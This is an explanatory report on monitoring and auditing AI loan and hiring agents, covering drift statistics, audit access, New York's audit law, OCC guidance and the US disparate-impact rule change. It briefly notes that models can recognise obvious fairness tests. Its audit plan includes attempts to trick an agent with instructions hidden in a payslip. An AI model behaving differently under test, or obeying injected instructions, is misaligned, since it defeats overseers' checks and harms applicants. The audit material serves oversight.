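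Lenders commonly check for changes in applicants or scores with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of people in each score band:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 a large change. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants, and only its scores have changed since release:

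| Predicted risk | Both groups at release | Group B now | All applicants now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| PSI | – | 0.55 | 0.006 |

For group B, the low and high bands each contribute 0.3 × ln 2.5, or 0.275. The overall index looks harmless despite the shift in group B, so the lender needs a separate index for each group. Small samples can raise the index by chance. With ten bands and 100 new applicants, it averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed.

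The population stability index (PSI) can't detect concept drift if the scores stay the same while the likelihood of repayment at each score changes. It also doesn't compare groups. *FairCanary* (2021) does, by checking whether two groups' score distributions are moving apart. A lender can run this check before it knows who will repay.

Checking often creates false alarms. A lender that runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A method called CUSUM adds up evidence instead:

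S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Here z is the number of standard errors by which this week's gap exceeds the gap at release. The lender investigates when S reaches 4. If the gap is 1.5 standard errors wider than at release every week, S grows by 1 a week and triggers an alarm after four weeks, although an ordinary weekly test would have found nothing significant. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once every six years on average, but a lender watching 20 independent gaps would get one roughly every four months. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between patient groups in clinical risk models, but describes this as an initial probe rather than a validated tool.

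### Late outcomes, small groups and hidden test files

If a lender defines default as missing payments within a year, it can't fully check this month's predictions for a year. Until then, it can compare approval rates, requests for documents, successful appeals and early missed payments across groups. These are only warning signs; early missed payments, for example, may not lead to default.

A small group's approval rate takes longer to measure precisely. With 40 applicants a month and an approval rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. Pooling a year's applicants reduces it to 2.3 points, but a problem that began last month would barely show in the pooled figure, so the lender can look at both the monthly and the yearly rates.

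Hidden test files give quicker results because the lender doesn't have to wait for enough real applicants. Each week it could send pairs of invented applications to its live agent. The files must look ordinary, since models can recognise obvious fairness tests. The lender also has to intercept any letters or payments and keep the files out of the agent's memory. Repeating the same files helps detect a change in the model, while new files modelled on recent applicants test whether it treats people like them fairly.

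The lender can analyse these pairs with a sequential test, which limits false alarms however often the lender checks the results. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Chugg and colleagues that does this. One version works like a series of bets. The lender starts with a notional $1 and ignores pairs where both applicants get the same decision. For each remaining pair, it multiplies its money by 1.2 if the agent favoured group A and by 0.8 if it favoured group B. If the agent is equally likely to favour either group, the lender can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If the agent favours group A in 80% of these pairs, the lender will typically reach $20 after about 30 of them. A second series of bets can test for bias towards group B.

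### When to pause, roll back and retest

A lender should decide how to respond before an alarm occurs, when nobody yet has a reason to explain it away. Its rules might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The lender plans a new prompt, tool or model | Repeat the release tests before the change affects real applicants |
| The vendor returns an unfamiliar version | Send all refusals to staff until the new version passes |
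| A monitoring test signals a wider gap | Pause automatic refusals and investigate |
| The lender confirms a fault | Restore the last version that passed, and reconsider affected applicants |

Pausing only refusals lets most good applicants get their loans without delay. But if the agent's fault is approving people who can't repay, the lender has to pause approvals as well.

Restoring an old version isn't always possible, as three of the four models in Facchini's first round show. A lender that depends on a vendor therefore needs a tested fallback, such as a scorecard, trained staff or an open model on its own computers. If the applicants have changed, the old version may also be just as wrong about them as the new one.

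When the lender retests a model, it should compare individual decisions as well as totals. If a new version approves 60 people whom the old one rejected and rejects 60 whom the old one approved, the approval rate stays the same. But if most of the newly approved are from group A and most of the newly rejected are from group B, the update has created a disparity. Facchini proposes retesting whenever the model changes, instead of on a fixed schedule.

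### Human decisions change too

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that lenders seldom test their staff by giving them the same file twice, even though a loan officer may be stricter late in the day or after a borrower defaults.

Human bias also persists. A review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. In the US experiment that Gao and colleagues modeled their study on, employers contacted applicants with White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That gap is larger than the gap in several recent language models, though a model answering a prompt isn't the same as an employer contacting a real applicant.

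People's bias can also move from one step of a process to another. Facchini cites a study of ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers could see. After the change, researchers no longer found discrimination when drivers accepted requests, but they did find it when drivers cancelled rides they had already accepted.

A lender could compare its own loan officers with the agent by sending both the same hidden files. If the officers' gap is 4 points and the agent's varies between 0 and 2, handing every case back to the officers after each alarm would make the disparity worse. The agent still needs closer monitoring because a vendor's update can change the decisions on every file overnight, while a change in one officer's habits affects only her own files.

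## Can auditors, examiners and rejected applicants check the system?

A lender that monitors its own agent may miss a fault or prefer not to look for one, so applicants, courts and regulators have reason to want an outside reviewer. The reviewer's findings depend largely on what the lender lets her see.

| Who checks | What they can usually see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own validation team | Real files, traces, the scoring model and its training data | Faults inside a vendor's language model, and assumptions the team shares with the builders |
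| An independent auditor paid by the lender | Whatever the contract provides | Anything outside the contract |
| A government examiner | Records the agency can demand | Facts the lender never recorded |
| A researcher or rejected applicant | Answers to test queries, or a single decision | Stored notes, tool results and other people's files |

A validation team is separate from the people who built the system. If the builders tested the agent only on payslips from large employers, the team can draw its own sample that includes small employers. But both groups work for the same executives, who may be impatient to launch. Both groups may also assume the income on file is correct and so fail to notice that a second job is missing.

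A paid auditor brings a fresh view, but the lender chooses her and sets her task. If the contract covers only the scoring model, she can truthfully report that the model treats both groups well, even if the agent asks one group for fewer documents. Examiners have legal powers an auditor lacks, but they visit for a limited time and must cover many other risks. US bank examination reports are also confidential, so a rejected applicant can't use one to support her complaint.

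Researchers can publish what they find, but they have trouble testing live lenders. Knowingly making a false statement on a loan application to a federally insured bank is a crime, so researchers can't simply send banks fictitious applications as they do with employers. Most paired tests in lending therefore use a language model and a prompt the researchers wrote instead of a real lender's system.

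### What test queries can't reveal

The simplest form of access lets an outsider send the system test files and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit and that auditors should also be able to examine a model's weights and internal activity. They also recommend access to material outside the model, such as its code, its training data and the developer's test results.

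Rare faults show why. Suppose a misleading note in the invented lender's agent affects one file in 500. An auditor who sends 200 random test files has a 67% chance of never triggering it:

(499/500)^200 = 0.67

She would need to test about 1,500 files for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and she would then have to recognise the odd result as a fault. If she could search the traces, she could find the note and read every file it affected. If the lender gave her a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory, no number of queries would reveal the problem.

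With access to a model's internals, an auditor can also find things that its answers don't show. Tripathy and Buckmann found racial differences inside a model that approved both groups equally, and an auditor who only sent queries would have missed them. An auditor should treat such a difference as a reason for more tests, not as a biased decision in itself. For a loan agent, the traces and original documents are probably more useful than the weights, because examining the language model wouldn't turn up bank statements that the agent never requested.

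Firms object that wider access exposes trade secrets and customers' data. An auditor can reduce both risks by working on the lender's computers under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor that sells its language model to thousands of firms is less likely than the lender to agree to this.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has come closest to testing whether compulsory audits work. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

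The audit is a short calculation of impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't cover age or disability. An employer can keep using the tool however low the ratios are, though other discrimination laws still apply.

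An audit can correctly report how often each group scores above the median and still miss a large disparity in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups take a test, and 520 from group A and 480 from group B score above the median. The published ratio is 480 / 520, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, it might pick 130 people from group A and 70 from group B, a ratio of 0.54.

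Auditors also have wide discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identified further problems with how reliable the data is and which groups the tests include. They sell software for these audits, so they stand to gain from a more demanding law, but they also know first-hand how the current one works.

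The larger problem is that few audits appeared. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, fewer than 5% in each case. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

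Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with bad results could also easily avoid publishing them by deciding that the law didn't apply. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If 25 of those 30 then conclude that the law doesn't cover them and don't publish, the public sees 75 audits, of which 93% look good. Only 70% of the original 100 did, so the published audits would give a false picture of the market even if each one were accurate.

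Publishing the audits did little for applicants either. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. Someone who did find one would learn how a tool had treated groups in the past, but not whether it had misread her résumé.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's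 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement. It is one of three firms that together produced more than half of the published audits, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

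This evidence shows that an audit requirement needs an inspector who can find out which firms use the tools. It doesn't show whether a good audit reduces discrimination, because too few employers took part and nobody compared their hiring with that of similar employers elsewhere. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer can't avoid this ban by skipping an audit, but a worker still has to prove a violation.

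### Bank examiners and the April 2026 guidance

Banks have a longer tradition of independent checks than employers do. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to have their models tested by people who had not built them. The two regulators, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises it.

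The new guidance still covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

If the invented lender were a large national bank, the guidance would apply to its scoring model but not to its agent. A validator following the guidance would have no reason to check how the agent had recorded an applicant's income. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the definition of "model" is also narrower than before, because it leaves out rule-based software that doesn't rest on a statistical, economic or financial theory.

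American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* defends the exclusion. It argues that applying the old framework rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption and that the OCC was right to stop, but it objects that the regulators put nothing in its place. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests its agents, and the bank would have to guess what answer they wanted. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks remain responsible for these risks. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports a similar view from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who said in May that she expected banks' other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of agents.

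By the summer, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine bank examination, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites Reuters. Examiners asked about its use in lending and customer checks, mainly to gather facts, and did not prescribe particular practices. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Much of that concern was about cyberattacks and financial stability rather than whether an agent treats applicants fairly.

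Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners' existing tools could help them make sure AI systems operate safely.

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law used to call artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term covers even an ordinary language model that summarises payslips, so the title is misleading to anyone who takes it to mean machines far more capable than people. The agency discloses that it wrote the framework with the help of an AI system and had a person review the text.

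The framework is most useful for ranking risk. The OCC suggests that a bank consider the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how much human oversight there is. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By this reasoning, the invented lender's agent belongs near the top because it rejects applicants and releases money without a person's approval. The same agent, with the same language model, would rank lower if it only prepared files for a loan officer.

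The credit given for oversight is the weak point, because a bank could move its agent to a lower tier by having an employee approve each refusal, even if she accepted nearly every recommendation without reading the file. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework describes a supervisor who monitors a system as someone with both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An examiner could apply the same standard to the employee by asking how many planted errors she caught last month.

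The framework has sixteen components in six groups, called pillars. The last pillar, assurance, is about evidence that controls keep working. It includes testing, documentation and auditability, supervision of vendors, and internal audit. Morrison Foerster explains that the rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how important the use is. The framework's guidance on monitoring covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. According to the framework, banks may also have to adapt their validation for systems whose answers vary from run to run, or whose vendors keep updating them.

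The OCC's framework offers suggestions to examiners and repeatedly describes what a bank "may" do. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster nevertheless tells its clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider. A bank's lawyers will probably prepare for questions on those points even if they don't have to. The framework also doesn't change a bank's legal duties, including those under Regulation B.

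### State examiners and insurance regulators

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published a playbook of questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request, and tiers for ranking risk. It could make the biggest difference at small banks, which are least likely to have a validation team and most likely to buy the whole system from a vendor. An examiner's questions may be the first independent check that such a system gets at the bank.

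In 2025, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) began circulating a draft AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of four questionnaires for states to pilot. An examiner can first ask how widely an insurer uses AI and how it governs that use. For high-risk systems, she can then ask for details of the model and its data. This spares an insurer with one minor chatbot a long inquiry. But the insurer fills in the answers, and if it doesn't consider its prior authorisation software high-risk, the examiner may never reach the detailed questions. She can guard against that by comparing the answers with patient complaints and the insurer's vendor contracts.

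### What one worker or applicant can prove

A rejected applicant has much less information than any examiner. The adverse action notice lists a few reasons, and US law entitles her to a free copy of the credit report the lender used. If the report includes a debt that isn't hers, she can have it corrected. But she can't see the agent's notes, learn that it asked other applicants for bank statements, or compare her file with theirs.

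Even if she somehow got the lender's approval rates, they would be weak evidence that bias caused her own rejection. The invented lender rejected 580 of the 1,000 applicants from group B. At group A's approval rate, it would have rejected 400. If bias caused the whole gap and didn't help anyone in group B get approved, then 180 of the 580, or 31%, were rejected because of it. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. These figures alone leave her well short of that standard, though they could support a claim on behalf of the whole group.

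Twenty-six Meta workers ran into this difficulty in July 2026. They sued the company, claiming that it had used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off and had targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Judge William Orrick declined to stop Meta from completing the dismissals, Wiessner (2026) reports in *Meta Employees' Lawsuit Shows That if AI Fires You*. Orrick said the basic problem with the workers' evidence was that "they were not in the rooms where it happened."

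The ruling addressed whether to block the dismissals and didn't settle whether Meta had discriminated. To show a pattern, the workers would need to know how many people Meta considered, how many of those had taken leave, and what share of each group it dismissed. To connect that pattern to AI, they would also need to know which tools managers used and how much weight they gave the results. Meta has that information, and the workers hadn't seen it when they had to ask the court for help.

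A court can order a company to hand over its records, as one did in the UnitedHealth case. But the Meta workers, like most US workers, had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. Wiessner explains that this prevents them from suing as a group or putting the case before a jury. Arbitration is also confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who isn't involved in the case, said that someone who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated couldn't share the evidence with colleagues. Each of them might have to pay an expert to find the same fault. Companies reply that arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, which may be true of a single dispute but not when many workers have to bring the same dispute separately.

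Rejected job applicants have usually signed no such agreement with the employer, and one of their cases, *Mobley v. Workday*, has gone forward in open court. Most people, though, must realistically rely on someone with access to the records to check the system for bias first.

### An audit plan for the lender's agent

Suppose the invented lender wants its agent to approve and reject personal loans on its own, and hires an outside auditor before releasing it. The audit should cover everything between the application and the letter the applicant receives. That includes the language model, its instructions and memory, the payslip reader, the scoring model, the text of the notices, and any employees who handle referred cases.

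For the first three months, the agent processes real applications and records what it would have done, while loan officers make the decisions. This gives the auditor real traces to examine without putting applicants at risk. She needs access to those traces, the original documents and the separate file of applicants' known or estimated groups. She also needs to be able to contact applicants and to run the exact version that the lender plans to release, with its memory intact. The lender's contract with each vendor should require the vendor to give her its test results and a record of changes. If a vendor refuses, her report should identify what she couldn't check.

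She and the lender agree on the tests and the limits before either has seen a result:

| What the auditor checks | Test | Finding that stops release |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on file | Compare 400 proposed refusals per group with the original documents, and ask those applicants what is missing | A wrong or missing fact changed the result in over 5% of either group's files, or the groups differ by 3 points |
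| Requests for evidence | Among applicants who state more income than their payslip shows, compare how often the agent asks for bank statements | The groups differ by over 5 points without a good reason |
| Names and neighbourhoods | Run 4,000 pairs of files through the agent | A reliable gap of 1 point or more |
| Stated reasons | Correct the cited problems in 100 proposed refusals and run them again | The decision stays the same in more than 5 |
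| Authority | Make 300 attempts to trick the agent into breaking its rules, for example with instructions hidden in a payslip | A single unauthorised payment |
| Records | Pick 59 decisions at random and reconstruct them | A single one that can't be reconstructed |

The limits are judgements, and another lender could defend different ones. The sample sizes depend on those limits. If the true rates of decisive errors in the first test are 2% and 5%, the auditor would expect about 8 files with such errors in one group and 20 in the other, a difference of just over two standard errors. In the paired test, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap with 4,000 pairs if the two versions get different decisions in 5% of pairs. At the airline agent's 23 cents a run, those 8,000 runs would cost about $1,840.

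The last two tests allow no failures, so their sizes come from a simpler calculation. If 5% of records were incomplete, the chance of drawing 59 complete ones would be:

0.95^59 = 0.048

If all 59 sampled records are complete, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the lender's records have gaps. Similarly, 300 failed attempts to trick the agent suggest a success rate below 1%, but only for tricks like the ones she tried, and an attacker may think of a better one.

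The first test takes most of the work, and it is also where the auditor is most likely to find something the lender doesn't know. At half an hour a file, 800 files take 400 hours. The lender may ask her to skip the calls to applicants and compare the files only with the documents. She should refuse, because the documents won't show a second job that nobody asked about.

An examiner's tests can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. As a condition of the system's release, she can require the lender to lend to a random sample of these applicants and report the results by a set date.

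The lender keeps the agreed plan, every test file, the versions it used and all the raw results, including those from failed and abandoned tests. Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications for 25 months, which is a sensible minimum for these records too. The auditor keeps a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the files. If anyone altered a file, the code would no longer match, so an examiner or a court could confirm years later that the evidence was the same. New York's experience suggests that the lender should also agree in advance to publish a summary whatever the outcome, with the number of applicants in each group as well as the ratios.

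A failed test needn't end the project. If the agent proposes too many wrong refusals, the lender can let it approve loans and send every refusal to staff while it fixes the fault. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment, it should lose all access to money until it passes the test again. The lender pays the auditor the same fee whatever she finds, and she reports to the board instead of the head of lending. Only the board can waive a limit, and it has to give its reasons in writing so the next examiner can ask about them.

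## Should firms answer for disparities they did not intend?

An auditor may find that nobody at the hypothetical lender meant to disadvantage group B. The agent's instructions never mention race, and changing the names on files doesn't change its decisions, yet the approval rates are still 60% and 42%. Whether the lender must do anything about its impact ratio of 0.70 depends on where it operates, what its loans are for and, in the United States, how courts read a lending statute from the 1970s.

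Until July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which abolished the test, explains that a lender could justify a disparity only if the practice causing it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with a smaller disparity.

The invented lender could easily have shown a business need, because it has to predict repayment. It would have had more trouble with the question of alternatives, because its search for a less discriminatory model had found one that used rent payments instead of postcodes, was almost as accurate and raised the impact ratio to 0.83. A court would have had to decide whether that model served the lender "as well" as the old one.

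### The case for liability

Software has no motives, and the people who build it rarely intend to exclude anyone. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, a rejected applicant has to show that a person wanted the result. Many opponents of the CFPB's rule raised this problem about automated credit models.

Showing that the lender knew about the gap may not be enough either. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a constitutional case from 1979, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of a policy's effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, the invented lender could lawfully keep the old model even after learning that the rent model would approve 70 more people in every 1,000 from group B and only 10 fewer from group A.

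Without an effects test, the lender also has little reason to look for the rent model. The search costs money, and the people who would benefit never learn that they were close to getting a loan. The profit motive to find creditworthy borrowers is weakest where the model underestimates a group, because a lender never sees the people it wrongly rejects repay. An industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to find such borrowers, whatever their group, but that is true only when lenders can see their mistakes.

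### The case against liability

A gap in approvals can also arise when a lender treats people in the same position alike. The invented lender might approve 75% of applicants with higher incomes and 30% of those with lower incomes, regardless of group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with higher incomes | 667 | 267 |
| Approved (75%) | 500 | 200 |
| Applicants with lower incomes | 333 | 733 |
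| Approved (30%) | 100 | 220 |
| Total approved | 600 | 420 |

The impact ratio is 0.70, although the groups have identical approval rates at each income level. Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that such a lender has done nothing wrong and shouldn't have to hire lawyers and statisticians to prove it. Under the effects test, the lender would have a good defence in showing that income predicts repayment, but this may be expensive and might not succeed. The table assumes the recorded incomes are right. If the agent misses second jobs more often in group B, some of the 733 people in that group's lower-income row are in the wrong row.

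A lender that fears a lawsuit may also adjust its approvals just to reach the target ratio. The invented lender could reach 0.80 by loosening the cut-off for group B alone. It could also get there by rejecting 75 more people from group A, since 420 / 525 is also 0.80, but that would help nobody. The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability encourages this kind of balancing, and that pressure to balance by race or sex raises constitutional concerns.

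Opponents of the rule replied that the agency's proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that credit, unlike university admission, has no fixed number of places. The rent model also shows that a lender can narrow a gap while applying the same model and cut-off to everybody. Still, a manager worried about a number may choose the easiest way to change it, and that risk is greater if regulators treat 0.80 as a target.

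Credit unions also complained to the CFPB that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* says that removing the test will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive credit programmes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the CFPB expects lower compliance costs but lacks the data to quantify the savings.

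### How the CFPB read the statute

The CFPB's rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for an effects test. Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy that the lender designed or applied intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait.

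The CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court said that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact if their text refers to the results of an action as well as its motive, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act met this standard partly because it forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Employment laws contain a similar phrase about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The CFPB found no such phrase in the credit law.

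The best counterexample is another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), which applies to home loans. It too simply forbids firms to discriminate because of race and other traits, yet the Court held in the same case that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than protected traits, an exemption they would not need if the section covered only intentional discrimination. By contrast, the credit act's exemptions let lenders do things that might otherwise count as disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that very similar words cover unintended disparities in mortgages and not in car loans.

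Consumer groups also cited the act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional". They argued that Congress must therefore have expected unintentional violations. The CFPB answers that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. The phrase also has a use without disparate impact, because the act requires lenders to send notices to rejected applicants, and a lender can break that duty by accident.

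The legislative history favours the consumer groups. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the act said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate-impact liability, as a guide. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation, relied on this history when it adopted the effects test in 1977. Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so it matters little that, as some supporters of the new rule point out, the act's key wording dates from 1974, two years before the report. The CFPB makes the stronger objection that the Supreme Court has never based disparate-impact liability on legislative history alone.

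Lower courts have generally accepted that the act covers disparate impact, as Black and colleagues noted, but few have examined the question closely. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts assumed it without deciding, and two others accepted it with little discussion, though a higher court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

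A rejected applicant can therefore still sue under the act and argue for an effects test. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the new rule doesn't bind them. But the act protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

### The comments and the lawsuits

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Some critics complained that the 30-day comment period ran over Thanksgiving. The agency replied that the number and detail of the comments showed that people had enough time. It also wrote that "policy cannot override the law", so it would have reached the same conclusion even if it had accepted that the effects test was useful.

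Several lenders who supported the change asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to test their own decisions. The CFPB declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It didn't prohibit the practice, but a cautious lawyer might have wanted a clear answer before letting a lender continue.

The first lawsuit began on 27 May with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington, DC. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs call the rule arbitrary and contrary to law, and also challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are fair-lending consultancies. They know how these tests work but also have a commercial interest in a rule that makes lenders want the tests.

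On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the suit also challenges two other parts of the rule, one that narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and one that restricts special lending programmes meant to reduce racial and other disparities.

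A court could strike down the rule because of how the CFPB adopted it, without deciding what the statute means. That would restore the old text of Regulation B, but a lender could still argue in a later case that the statute doesn't cover unintended disparities.

### Laws that still reach unintended disparities

The rule changed only Regulation B. The CFPB itself names several federal laws that cover disparate impact:

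| Federal law | Decisions it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Doesn't cover age or disability |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment of people aged 40 or over | Courts disagree about whether job applicants can use it this way |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment, and businesses open to the public | Covers only disability |
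| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Doesn't cover most other consumer loans |

None of these would normally help the hypothetical lender's applicants. A personal loan for a car falls outside the Fair Housing Act, although a loan to repair a house may fall within it. The law on health insurance is less settled, because federal appeals courts disagree about how far the disability laws for federally funded programmes and public services apply to unintended effects.

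Federal agencies are also less willing to enforce the laws that do apply. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, an April 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. This leaves more of this enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

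Some states have gone further than federal law. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by saying they relied on an automated tool. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut's civil rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing but doesn't have to. Employers therefore have a reason to test, but can't escape liability just by showing that they did. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, cover credit, and Massachusetts has already brought a case over lending.

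### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate of the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also objected to a rule that automatically rejected people without at least a green card, and said Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up fair-lending tests and internal controls and to report to the state.

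Scoring borrowers by their college's default rate is a good example of what the two sides disagree about. Two graduates might have the same income and perfect payment records, but one went to a college where 4% of former students default and the other to a college where 12% do. The second graduate gets a worse score because of what other people did. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the penalty falls disproportionately on them, even though nobody at the lender intended that.

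The college's default rate may still help predict repayment, particularly for recent graduates with little credit history. Under an effects test, the question would be whether the lender could predict repayment about as well from the applicant's own record. The state negotiated a settlement without a court ruling on that question, so the case doesn't establish that this use of default rates is unlawful. Under the new Regulation B, the CFPB would have to show that Earnest intended the rate to work as a proxy for a protected trait.

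### Workday and the liability of vendors

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claim to continue, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. If the law had required proof of intent, that dismissal would probably have ended the case.

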